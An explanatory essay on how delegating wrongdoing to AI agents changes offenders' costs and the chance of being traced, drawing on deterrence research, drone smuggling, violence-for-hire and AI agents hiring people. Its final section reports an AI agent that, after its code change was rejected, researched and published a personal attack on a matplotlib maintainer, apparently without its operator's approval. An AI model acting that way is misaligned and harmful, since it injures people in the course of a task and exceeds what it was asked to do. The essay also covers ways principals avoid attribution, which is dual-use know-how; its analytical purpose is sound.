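# How AI agents lower the personal cost and attribution risk of wrongdoing

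## How offenders weigh gain against risk, and where AI agents enter

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. It can search a mailbox, fill in forms, send messages or make payments. A person who gives it a dishonest or harmful task does not have to perform the act, which changes the personal deterrents to wrongdoing. People have always faced such deterrents in addition to legal penalties. Wrongdoing takes effort and is sometimes dangerous, and most people dislike thinking of themselves as cheats. Accomplices may refuse to help or may tell others, and the police or an employer may find out who was responsible. Criminologists, economists and psychologists studied these deterrents long before AI agents existed, so applying their results to agents involves a good deal of inference.

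An employee who wants to claim 400 dollars for a client dinner that never happened could do it in three ways. Working alone, the employee can alter an old receipt, fill in the form and sign it. The employee can also ask a human assistant to file the claim, but the assistant may wonder which client it was, may refuse, and will remember the request either way. Or the employee can give an AI agent access to the mailbox and the expenses system and tell it to recover as much as possible for last month. The agent then gathers receipts, finds a calendar entry that fits, writes a justification and submits the claim. In this third case, the employee has not asked a colleague for help and may not have typed anything false.

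A principal is a person who instructs someone or something else to act, such as an employee who gives a task to a human assistant or an AI agent. The assistant is a human agent, a person who acts on a principal's instructions. Giving the task to an AI agent or other software is machine delegation. Software can also refuse a task if its developer has given it a guardrail, which is a rule, instruction or training that makes an AI system decline harmful requests.

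It also matters where the AI agent runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can keep records and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, outside its developer's view. A record of the employee's instruction may therefore exist on the provider's servers or only on the employee's laptop. This affects attribution, which means establishing which person is behind an act. Attribution is easy for an expense claim because it carries the employee's name, and the only doubt is whether anybody will notice that the dinner is fictitious. In an anonymous fraud against strangers, attribution may be the hardest part of the investigation.

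### Putting the costs on one scale

The standard method comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay from 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected utility of the offence exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere, utility being the economists' measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment expressed in money, p for the probability of conviction and U for utility. The expected utility of the offence is then

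p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

The offender gets the gain Y whether or not they are convicted, but incurs the punishment f only if they are. For someone whose utility rises in proportion to money, the expression simplifies to Y − p·f, the gain minus the punishment multiplied by the probability of conviction.

Becker counted psychological gains within Y and swept most other influences into one catch-all variable. Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, gave the remaining costs a term of their own. In their model an offender attacks a target only if the gain, less the sanction weighted by its probability, less other costs such as shame or a victim's resistance, exceeds some minimum profit. Splitting up those other costs, and setting the minimum profit at zero, gives a formula with room for everything that machine delegation might change. A person offends if

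b > e + h + g + p·s

Here b is the gain, e is the effort, h is the bodily harm the offender expects to suffer, and g is the moral cost, meaning the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as a wrongdoer. The chance that someone identifies and punishes the offender is p, and s is the sanction, which includes any court penalty, a lost job or the contempt of friends. Dependence on helpers is covered by these same terms: a helper's fee adds to e, a helper who might talk raises p, and one who refuses may prevent the offender from obtaining b.

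The figures in the table below are invented. They describe a theft because, unlike padding an expense claim, it can carry a risk of injury. The offender either breaks into a shop's stockroom in person or has an AI agent file false refund claims with the same shop, for a gain of 10 either way.

| | In person | AI agent, little chance of tracing | AI agent, provider's records available |
|---|---|---|---|
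| Effort (e) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected bodily harm (h) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral cost (g) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected sanction (p·s) | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 |
| Total cost | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Does a gain of 10 cover it? | No | Yes | No |

Delegation halves the cost, and the theft pays. If the provider of a hosted model keeps records that lead investigators to the principal, p rises to 0.3 and the cost is back at 12. The sign of the change in p therefore matters a great deal, though it does not settle everything. Suppose the AI agent left p exactly where it was, at 0.2. The costs would come to 9 and the theft would still pay, because the danger has gone and the moral cost has shrunk. Rearranging the formula gives the highest risk the offender will accept:

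p* = (b − e − h − g) / s

This is 4/30, or about 0.13, for the break-in and 7/30, or about 0.23, for the refund fraud. If records raised p from 0.2 to 0.22, using the AI agent would be riskier than using the crowbar, but the theft would still be worth committing.

Nagin and colleagues use the same kind of threshold to work out how much crime results. Opportunities differ in risk, and they suspect that low-risk ones are scarce, because owners secure most things of value and thieves soon take the rest. In one illustrative version, the share of opportunities with a risk below p* equals p* cubed. Raising p* from 4/30 to 7/30 would then make more than five times as many opportunities attractive. That multiple depends on an assumed curve and invented figures, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. Any fall in h or g makes more opportunities attractive, as long as the opportunities themselves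 have not become riskier.

### Certainty and severity

The term p·s implies that doubling the chance of punishment deters exactly as much as doubling the punishment. Writers on crime have doubted this since the Enlightenment. The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in the 1760s that the certainty of punishment restrains people more than its cruelty, and that a moderate penalty people are certain to face makes a stronger impression than a harsher one they might escape.

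Nagin refines the principle in *Deterrence*, a review of the modern research. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor then brings charges, that a court convicts, and that a judge imposes a sanction. Almost all the evidence for deterrence concerns the first of these. Nagin argues that the certainty of apprehension (the probability that someone identifies and catches the offender) deters crime, and that the severity of the legal consequences does much less. One explanation he offers is that an arrest itself harms the offender, because family and friends hear of it and the offender's reputation suffers, whatever the court later decides.

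The best evidence on severity comes from cases where the penalty rises sharply and little else changes. In Florida, offenders move from the juvenile to the adult courts at 18 and face much heavier sentences. Lee and McCrary, whose study Nagin reviews, looked for a drop in offending at that birthday and found one so small that they could not distinguish it from zero. California's three-strikes law did have an effect, but a modest one for such a large penalty. People with two qualifying convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people who had been tried for a second qualifying offence but convicted of a lesser offence.

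Policing experiments are more encouraging. In Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police, Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose some of these hot spots to receive, on average, twice the usual number of patrols. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% relative to the hot spots that kept ordinary patrols. Nagin and colleagues count 25 tests of hot-spot policing, of which 20 found significant reductions in crime with no signs that it had simply moved to nearby areas.

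These results may not fully carry over to a person at a keyboard. Patrols deter mainly because offenders see them and drop the idea. Nagin calls this the sentinel role of police and thinks it matters more than their work after a crime, when most offenders have already left. Someone using an AI agent to file false refund claims would not see a patrol. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force, creating a natural experiment. Robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud were less affected, and fraud is much closer to what an AI agent can do.

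*The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, a later Danish study by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, deals with identification itself. It uses a May 2005 reform that let police add almost anyone facing a serious charge to the national DNA register. Within months, the share of charged people whose profiles were added rose from 4% to almost 40%. Whether a person was charged shortly before or shortly after the reform was close to chance, so the study compares those two groups. Registration cut reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

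A DNA register also makes crimes easier to solve, so registered offenders who reoffend show up more often in the statistics, which hides part of the deterrence. Anker and colleagues used the laboratory's delays to isolate the deterrent effect. A DNA sample took weeks to process, so a charge that police filed within days of the offence could not have come from a match, and a fall in such quick charges reflects deterrence alone. They estimate that a 1% rise in the probability of detection reduces crime by 2.7% over three years. Of the deterrence studies here, this one comes closest to the question of tracing an AI agent's act to its principal, because the register helps investigators link physical traces to a name. However, the people in the register had already faced a charge and could expect the police to hold their profile, while someone who misuses a hosted model for the first time may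 not know what its provider keeps.

Other reviewers also rank certainty above severity as a deterrent, though they differ on how well deterrence works overall. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call the general evidence mixed, but see considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity.

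The reason the probability of punishment (p) deters more than its severity (s) is less clear. Becker inferred that offenders like risk, so they prefer a small chance of a heavy penalty to a large chance of a light one, even when the expected punishment is the same. Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett (2017), in *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology*, a review of behavioural economics in the field, suggest instead that each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. They cite a study of tax evasion by Klepper and Nagin in which any chance of criminal prosecution above zero deterred people, and further increases in that chance made no difference. On either explanation, p·s is too simple a measure of deterrence, and a legislature that responded to the delegation of wrongdoing to AI agents only with longer sentences would be relying on the weaker deterrent.

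### What offenders believe about the risk

Nobody who is deciding whether to offend knows the true value of p. They weigh perceived risk instead, which is how likely they believe they are to get caught. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the police deter crime when they make would-be offenders think they are more likely to be caught, and offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. That ignorance is one reason longer sentences have so little effect.

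Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga, in *Deterring Delinquents*, followed high-risk young people in Denver to see how they form beliefs about the risk of arrest. The young people adjusted their earlier beliefs based on their own offences and arrests and what they saw happen to their friends. In this account, an arrest raises their estimate of the risk, and each unpunished crime lowers it. People who have never offended tend to guess too high, an error that Tittle, an earlier researcher, called "the shell of illusion". Those in Denver who thought arrest more likely committed fewer thefts and violent acts, while those who expected more excitement and status from crime committed more.

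Most people have no such experience with AI agents. Suppose that a provider's records put the true p at 0.3, as in the table, but the principal believes it is 0.1. The principal estimates the costs at 6, goes ahead, and faces a 0.3 chance of punishment. The records help investigators, but they did not deter the principal. Conversely, a person who wrongly believes that someone at the company reads every message may hold back from a fraud that nobody would have traced. If the first few false claims go through, the principal learns that the risk is low, and may learn this faster with an AI agent that can file many claims in an afternoon.

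Information can change such beliefs, which is part of the case for warning messages. A review by Pogarsky and colleagues describes an experiment by Pickett and others in which people who learned the actual arrest rates changed their own estimates by 7 to 10 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of that size might not change behaviour. Some studies in the review found that changes in the chance of detection did not influence offending when that chance was below a threshold of about 0.3. Every value of p in the worked example is at or below that threshold, so the example may overstate how responsive offenders are.

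The DNA study gives some reason not to rely too heavily on the threshold. Registration added only 3 to 4 percentage points to the share of crimes in which the police identified the offender, yet reoffending fell steeply. Perhaps the registered offenders greatly overestimated how likely the database was to identify them.

### Offenders who do not calculate

Many offenders seem not to weigh gain against risk. Van Winden and Ash (2012) say the economic model offers useful insights into incentives but predicts a wide range of criminal behaviour badly. Interviews with offenders partly support this criticism. Wright, Caspi and colleagues (2004), in *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?*, cite a study of 113 Californian robbers, more than half of whom reported no planning before their last crime. In another study, of burglars in St. Louis, about two thirds avoided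 thinking about capture. If the people who commit most crime ignore the risk of capture, AI agents that raise or lower that risk will have little effect on their decisions.

Becker anticipated part of this and denied that his approach assumed perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". It requires only that people generally offend less when the costs rise. A burglar who never thinks about prison but always chooses the house without an alarm meets that condition, and researchers who interviewed frequent offenders agree that they consider risk when choosing targets.

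Wright and colleagues then tested the objection directly, using data on 1,002 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and trained observers had rated the participants' self-control from the age of three. At 18 and 21, they estimated how many times they would get caught if they committed a given offence on ten different days. The offences included shoplifting, burglary, car theft and using stolen credit cards. At 26, the participants reported which of 48 offences they had committed in the past year.

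Wright and colleagues compared people's answers about getting caught with their later offending, and found that perceived risk had its greatest effect on the people most prone to crime. This suggests that impulsive people do not ignore risk. The researchers' explanation is that someone who would never steal does not consider the chance of getting caught, much as a vegetarian does not respond to the price of beef. In the formula, such a person has a g so large that no realistic p makes a difference.

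The Dunedin result is a correlation over time, not an experiment, and the data don't include how rewarding the participants expected crime to be. Still, it is better evidence on serious offenders than students' stated intentions. Earlier studies, many of which asked university students about imaginary scenarios, had given contradictory answers. *Enduring Individual Differences and Rational Choice Theories of Crime* found that low self-control and the perceived costs and benefits of a crime had comparably large effects on people's intentions to commit it.

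If the vegetarian comparison is right, the people to watch as AI agents become common are those whose conscience has so far kept them from weighing gain against risk at all. Experiments on delegated cheating test whether delegating to a machine lowers g. Where it does, some of these people would begin to consider the risk, p, when deciding whether to offend.

The type of offence also matters. Pogarsky and colleagues report that beliefs about sanctions deter white-collar crime most, perhaps because people commit it in a cool frame of mind. Refund fraud and false expenses are white-collar offences, which suggests that p deters them to some extent. An AI agent might weaken that effect. Setting one up for a fraud takes planning and leaves time for second thoughts, but an employee whose agent already has access to the mailbox and the expenses system only needs to type a sentence, which they could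 do on a passing temptation.

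## Physical danger and presence at the scene

A burglar has to enter the building, and while inside may fall, meet an angry owner or run into a police patrol. Of these risks, only injury belongs to h, the expected bodily harm. A 5% chance of an injury that the burglar would pay 40 to avoid gives an h of 2, the value in the worked example. Arrest on the spot belongs to p, the chance of punishment. It helps to divide p according to when the capture happens. If q is the chance of capture at the scene, and r is the chance that investigators later find an offender who got away, then

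p = q + (1 − q)·r

If q is 0.1 and r is 0.11, p is about 0.2, the figure for the break-in. A witness can raise q by calling the police at once, or r by describing the burglar afterwards. An offender who stays at home avoids both h and q. If the remote method leaves as much evidence as a burglary would, r stays the same and p falls to 0.11.

Frequent offenders consider risk when they choose targets, and much of that risk seems to come from being present at the scene. When Denmark lost its police in 1944, robbery, which requires the offender to face the victim, rose much more than fraud. It is harder to show that offenders fear injury specifically, because a target that carries a risk of injury usually carries a risk of arrest too. A burglar who prefers an empty house, for example, may be afraid that the owner would hurt him or that the owner would call the police.

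Cocaine traffickers have long used semisubmersibles, makeshift vessels that ride just above the waterline. The main danger to their crews is often the voyage. In 2023 the authorities seized one off Colombia with nearly three tons of cocaine and two dead bodies aboard. In CBS News' *Drone "narco sub" — equipped with Starlink antenna — seized* (2025), Henry Shuldiner of the think tank InSight Crime says that traffickers have trouble assembling crews for these "coffins".

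### Machines that go in the offender's place

In July 2025 the Colombian navy announced that it had seized an uncrewed semisubmersible, the first found in South American waters. It could carry 1.5 tons of cocaine but was empty, and the navy believed that traffickers were testing it. With no crew aboard, nobody risks drowning, and Shuldiner notes that there are also no captured sailors to cooperate with the authorities. Juana Cabezas, a Colombian researcher, told reporters that Mexican cartels had hired engineers to develop uncrewed vessels as early as 2017.

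Even without a crew to question, the navy identified the vessel's owner as the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest trafficking group, although identifying an organisation is much easier than convicting a person. The people who build such vessels also still risk prison, because Colombian law punishes building, selling or possessing a semisubmersible with up to 14 years. The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) mentions a few earlier uncrewed craft in the Mediterranean and a case reported by the Indian police. These finds, one of them on a trial run, are too few to show how common the method is, and police and navies were still seizing crewed vessels with several tons aboard in the same year.

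Prison drones are far more common. Someone who throws a parcel over a prison wall has to stand beside a guarded building, while a drone pilot can stay some distance away. HMPPS, the prison service for England and Wales, recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025 and 1,497 in the year to March 2026, a fall of 13%. The 2025 figure was up 43% on the year before, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Prison Services records 43 per cent annual increase in drone incidents*.

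The figures include a drone incident only if staff saw the drone, and several drones seen together count as one incident. HMPPS warns that a rise may simply reflect more focused reporting, and by the same reasoning a fall may reflect less focused reporting. In the year when drone sightings fell, finds of drugs in prisons rose by 1% to 26,630, the highest number in the series. Drugs also arrive by other routes, and finds depend on how hard staff search, but there is no clear sign in the figures that smugglers are giving up.

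The counts also don't show how often pilots get caught. A senior detective in Manchester, quoted in The Independent's *Prisons unable to keep up with crisis of drones delivering drugs*, explained why drones attract organised criminals: "We don't police the airspace." Yet two police operations against prison drones in 2025 led to nine arrests. A pilot who avoids the guards at the prison wall is still somewhere on the ground, operating the drone.

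For *Crime by Drone*, a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Ginn and Goodwin (2025) consulted Ukrainian drone pilots about what criminals could do with drones. They conclude that drones have dramatically reduced the operational risks of crime, but they also find people involved at almost every stage. Engineers and workshops maintain the drones, spotters and couriers mark drop sites, and someone has to collect what is dropped. Gangs still employ hitmen, because a precise drone attack requires detailed reconnaissance and either a skilled pilot or automated targeting. Investigators can trace a recovered drone to its operator through its serial number or stored data, though damage or deliberate erasure often prevents this.

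The danger to the people being attacked can grow. In 2025 traffickers in Colombia used a drone to bring down a helicopter taking part in coca eradication, killing all 12 officers on board. The attackers could do this while staying out of range of the officers' weapons.

Even without AI agents, remote control removed most of the physical danger and the need to be at the scene. Ginn and Goodwin report that Mexican cartels first used modified commercial drones for smuggling in 2010. Europol, the European Union's police agency, says that in 2022 organised crime began using uncrewed systems in the air, on the ground and at sea. According to Riehle's (2026) summary, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, the agency calls the result "crime-at-a-distance" and expects the machines to act with growing autonomy and coordination. Some pilots now sell their services online, according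 to the same Europol study, quoted in Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*.

More autonomy would reduce h very little, since a remote pilot is already safe from injury, but it could lower q. A person who gives a machine its task and leaves won't be at the controls when the police arrive. Autonomy could also let one person run several machines, whereas a remotely controlled drone generally needs a pilot's attention throughout the flight. Riehle reports that the police have only a limited ability to counter criminal use of uncrewed systems at scale, so more machines alone would make capture less likely.

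### Offences that have no scene

Fraud committed entirely online had an h of zero long before anyone could delegate it to an AI agent. The worked example changed both the crime, from a break-in to refund claims, and who carried it out, from a person to an AI agent. Only the first change removed the physical danger. If the thief files the false claims by hand and the chance of punishment stays at 0.2, the costs are 1 for effort, 3 for the moral cost and 6 for the expected sanction. They total 10, which equals the gain, so the thief ends up no better off. Switching from the break-in to refund claims saves 2, and online shopping makes that saving possible without an AI agent. The further fall from 10 to 6 depends on the AI agent, which lowers the moral cost and the chance of getting caught.

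An AI agent can still affect h indirectly. Somebody who knows how to force a door but could not run a convincing fraud might switch to fraud once an agent can do the difficult parts. The switch would remove the physical danger for that person, because fraud involves none.

### Strangers who take the danger for a fee

Violence usually requires somebody at the scene. The person who wants it done can pass the danger to a tasker, someone hired online for a single job. Europol calls this trade "violence as a service" and set up a taskforce called GRIMM in April 2025 to deal with it. In the first year, police in 11 countries made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people with links to the trade (Blackburn, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests*, 2026). By June 2026, investigators had also found more than 15,000 online accounts (ABC News, *Children are being recruited as criminals at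 an 'industrial scale'*, 2026).

Many of the taskers are teenagers, and some are as young as 13. The Norwegian police say in *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (Politiet, 2025) that criminal networks deliberately use young perpetrators to reduce their own risk and hide from investigators. Riehle (2025) gives the same explanation in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*. Both accounts give law enforcement's view of the networks' motives, but that view fits the networks' incentives.

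The cost formula may explain why the taskers are so often young. In the worked example, the break-in has a cost of 12 for whoever carries it out, counting effort, danger, conscience and expected punishment. A well-informed adult with the same fears would want a fee of at least 12, and the principal would not pay that for a gain of 10. Hiring a stranger makes sense only if the stranger's costs are lower or the stranger accepts something other than money. Blackburn reported in April 2026 that Swedish law did not allow children under 15 to be prosecuted, which removes much of their expected punishment (p·s). The Norwegian police say recruits receive status or a feeling of belonging as well as cash, and the Denver study linked expected status to more offending.

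A tasker can also agree to low pay because nobody has explained what the job is, so they don't know to ask for more to cover the danger. They may not be criminally liable either, depending largely on what they knew.

The total danger may well rise when the work passes to novices. In March 2025 a gunman in Stockholm shot at a group of teenagers who had just left a gym, wounding one and killing 16-year-old Rio Berg. Swedish investigators said the gunman was another teenage boy, recruited to kill, and that Berg had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, described the trade to ABC News as "a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme".

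Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) breaks down the first 193 arrests by the GRIMM taskforce: 63 people suspected of carrying out or planning attacks, 84 recruiters, 40 people who provided other help, and only 6 instigators. The low number of instigators is what one would expect if distance protects the people who order and pay for attacks, but one instigator can order many attacks, so there may be few to arrest. The figures also do not give the chance of capture for any group. The number of recruiters is more informative, because recruiters did not have to go near a victim and the police still caught more of them than of the attackers. Part of the reason may be that GRIMM concentrates on recruitment, as TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* notes, but recruitment on social media also leaves messages and accounts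 for investigators to find.

Organisers living abroad may face little danger from their victims, but distance does not guarantee safety from the police. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five men on suspicion of organising or recruiting for serious violence, some of it in Scandinavia. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) describes one of them, a 21-year-old Swede arrested in Sitges, as a suspect in around 20 violent offences. He allegedly trained young recruits and supplied them with weapons.

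### AI agents that hire people

The recruiters in these cases were human. De Bolle said that artificial intelligence, together with the number of young people on digital platforms, was "heaven for criminal networks", but she did not describe a case of an AI agent recruiting anyone. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents could soon do so. He says that an AI agent with a payment card and an account on a labour platform can already hire a person to drive a car, move an object or meet somebody, so it does not need better robots to commit physical crimes, as many writers have assumed it would. In his scenarios the AI agent divides a crime into small jobs, each legal and innocent in appearance, and gives them to taskers who do not know about one another.

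Krook's main example of the necessary infrastructure is RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026. AI agents can connect to it directly, search for people by place and skill, and post jobs. The site holds the payment until the job is finished. Its suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package. According to RentAHuman, the site has more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't show how many jobs have been completed, and he notes that some users have called the site a scam.

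*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary website. AI agents may not have posted all 99, because a person can use the same connections, and the count would have missed any software that posted through a web browser. Taskers could not tell whether a person or software had posted a listing, because the site labelled the poster as "human" on nearly every listing, including all 99.

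Very little of this activity could have transferred physical danger to anyone. Fewer than one in ten listings required the tasker to be in a particular place. Taskers had also filled only 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer according to the study's breakdown by channel, or about 2% according to its separate total of 295 filled places. One in-person errand, posted by an AI agent, was to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

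Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse, including mass account creation, impersonation of job applicants and fraudulent referrals. None involved violence or sabotage. The listing closest to physical danger was for a tasker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. The absence of violent jobs is only mildly reassuring, because a person planning an assault would be unlikely to advertise it on a public website, and a crime divided up as Krook describes would look like a series of errands. That resemblance also makes his scenario hard to confirm. Neither study documents a violent crime for which an AI agent hired the people who carried it out.

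If such a case does occur, the AI agent will make a difference mostly by doing the recruiter's job. The tasker at the scene runs the same risk whoever sent the message, and the principal at home was already safe from injury. But GRIMM's investigators arrested 84 recruiters, all people who had something to lose and whom the police could question. An AI agent in that role would leave one fewer person between the tasker and the principal, and could negotiate with many taskers at once. One RentAHuman account, which was connected through software and used "Claude" as one of its display names, posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

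Hiring also creates records that a solitary burglar would not leave. Krook points out that the principal has to give the AI agent card details or a login before it can pay anyone. The platform then has an account, a written job description and a payment, and the tasker has a copy of the instructions. Cryptocurrency may hide the payer better, but only 13 of the 303 listings gave their price in cryptocurrency. A principal who sends a tasker avoids danger and the risk of arrest at the scene, but investigators may be more likely to trace the job afterwards.

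## Tracing an AI agent's act to a person

Police can't catch someone in the act when the offence is a false refund claim sent from home. For offences like this, q is zero, so p, the chance of punishment, equals r, the chance that investigators find the offender later. Someone has to notice the offence, work out which account or machine it came from, connect that to a person and prove what the person did. r is roughly the product of the chances that each step succeeds. If each of the four steps has a 0.8 chance of success, r is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

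An AI agent makes it harder to trace an act to a person, because finding the software does not by itself identify who was behind it. Investigators have to establish whether an AI agent was involved, who operated it, and whether that person intended the result. Evidence that settles one of these points can leave the other two open.

### How much certainty there was to lose

Online crime rarely led to punishment even before AI agents. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimates from a household survey that there were 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 31% on the year before. It also estimates that there were about 692,000 computer misuse offences, which include hacking and malicious software. Only about one in 14 computer misuse offences is reported to the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, according to Turner in *ONS*, a trade-press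 article on an earlier round of the survey. For a typical offence of this kind, r could therefore hardly exceed 0.07, even if the police solved every reported case.

The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2022 to 2023* gives a charge or summons rate of 5.7% for recorded offences other than fraud and computer misuse. If the police charged someone in the same share of reported computer misuse cases, r would be 1/14 × 0.057, or about 0.004, which is one offence in 250. This is a rough estimate because the charge rate comes from other crimes, and not every charge leads to a conviction. The estimate may well be too high. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's calculation that police staff who specialise in cyber crime each had 448 offences to deal with in a year, up from about 311 in 2020.

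With the sanction of 30 from the worked example, an r of 0.004 gives an expected sanction of 0.12. The deterrents to filing false refund claims by hand would then total 4.12 (1 for effort, 3 for conscience and 0.12 for punishment), against a gain of 10. If an AI agent removed the risk of punishment entirely, the total would fall only to 4. If most people still don't commit online fraud, the likely reasons include conscience, lack of skill and an exaggerated idea of the risk. People's estimate of the risk could fall a long way if they came to believe that AI agents are untraceable, whether or not that is true.

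The one-in-250 chance of being charged applies to a single offence. An AI agent makes it easy to commit 250, and if the chances were independent, a person who did so would have a 63% chance of facing at least one charge. In practice the chances are linked, because false claims that share an account or a turn of phrase tend to be discovered together, and one investigation may uncover them all.

### From the false claim to the instruction

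Suppose a shop notices a run of refund claims for parcels that did arrive. Its records show which customer accounts made the claims, when, and from which internet addresses. These records can mislead investigators even when no AI agent is involved. The accounts may belong to customers whose passwords were stolen, and an internet address may lead to a rented server or a connection that many people share. The shop also knows where it sent the refunds, even if an AI agent made the claims. The police may therefore find the thief by following the money, without ever learning what software wrote the claims.

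The police usually have to infer an AI agent's involvement from speed, regularity and style, because the text of a claim does not normally show which model produced it. This makes it hard to link the customer accounts to an account with a model provider. If the thief used a hosted model, the provider may have the whole exchange on its servers, but the police need to know which provider to ask. If the thief ran an open-weight model at home, there is no provider account to find, and the police have to find the thief some other way before they can look for the instructions.

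Once investigators have the thief's computer, they may find more on it than a provider's servers would hold. Some software for running AI agents keeps the agent's instructions and its notes from earlier sessions in ordinary files. The thief can edit or delete those files and has a strong reason to, while a provider has no such reason to destroy evidence. Whether the thief uses a hosted or an open-weight model largely determines who holds that evidence.

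Work can also pass between AI agents. One might draft the claims and hand them to another, run by a different company, to submit. The second company's log would then contain an innocent-looking request from software to submit some forms, with no person named. Investigators would have to work back through each company's records to find the original instruction, and one missing log could stop them.

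If the police find a provider account, the next step is to identify who paid for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, separates content, meaning what users type or upload and what the model returns, from non-content data such as a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. Payment details are a good lead, but they can point to an employer, a parent or the victim of a card theft, and a company account might have fifty users. To show who was using the account, the police generally need evidence from outside the AI system, such as a phone's location, a witness or the device that was used.

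Finally, investigators need proof of what that person asked the agent to do. Under OpenAI's policy for government requests, US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain content, while a subpoena can be enough for non-content data. On a valid request, the company will preserve a user's data for 90 days and can extend this by another 90. Without such a request, it might not keep the records, so they could be gone if investigators take a year to identify the right account.

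Investigations that cross borders take even longer. OpenAI answers some requests from foreign authorities directly, but for others the authorities must obtain US legal process through treaties or other government channels. If the suspect lives in a country that will not arrest them, even a complete chain of evidence may identify them without leading to punishment, leaving p close to zero.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

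In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, to make the library faster. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

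The AI agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use a computer's programs and accounts with little supervision. The agent also published a log of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), which lists the steps: looking up Shambaugh's past contributions, noting that the project had accepted his 25% speed-up but not the agent's 36% one, writing the post, putting it online and linking to it from the closed proposal. heise's *WTF* reports that the agent apologised in a second post a day later. The log described the agent's conduct in detail but did not reveal who had set the agent up.

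Shambaugh investigated the attack himself and published the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. GitHub's data show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. A person could hardly have kept this up, so an AI agent was very probably involved. The attack appeared eight hours in, and somebody could still have typed an order for it during those eight hours.

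The constant activity also obscured a possible clue, since the hours when people are active online often reveal their time zone. When Shambaugh plotted the account's activity by time of day, he thought the result mostly reflected when American users were writing to it.

About six days after the attack, the AI agent's principal came forward anonymously. The statement appeared on the AI agent's own blog, so its writer evidently controlled the site. This is some evidence that the writer operated the AI agent, but it does not reveal who the writer is, and The Shamblog still treats the person as unverifiable. The principal claimed to have switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see all of the AI agent's activity. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location but decided not to publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The AI Incident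 Database's *Incident 1373* names neither the operator nor the underlying model.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the AI agent was untraceable, as Shambaugh called it, because he had only public traces and what an anonymous person chose to tell him. GitHub and the model providers may have email addresses, login records and payment details that he could not see. A private person can try to get such records through a civil case, and OpenAI (2026) has published a procedure for lawyers to serve it with demands for user data. A claimant would first need some reason to think that OpenAI, rather than another company, had supplied the model.

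The affair also produced a wrong that was easy to trace to a person. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack and published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. No court was involved, but readers knew whom to blame. The sanction s in the cost formula includes this kind of contempt, which, like prosecution, requires knowing who was responsible.

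The principal denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source software. They told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and propose the changes. Their later messages were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

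Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the AI agent wrote and published the attack without the principal instructing or approving it, a 20% chance that the principal directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no AI agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it. By these figures, there is a 95% chance that an AI agent was involved and, if one was, about a 21% chance (20/95) that the principal directed or approved the attack. The estimates are one victim's judgement, though he explains them at length, and they don't identify the principal.

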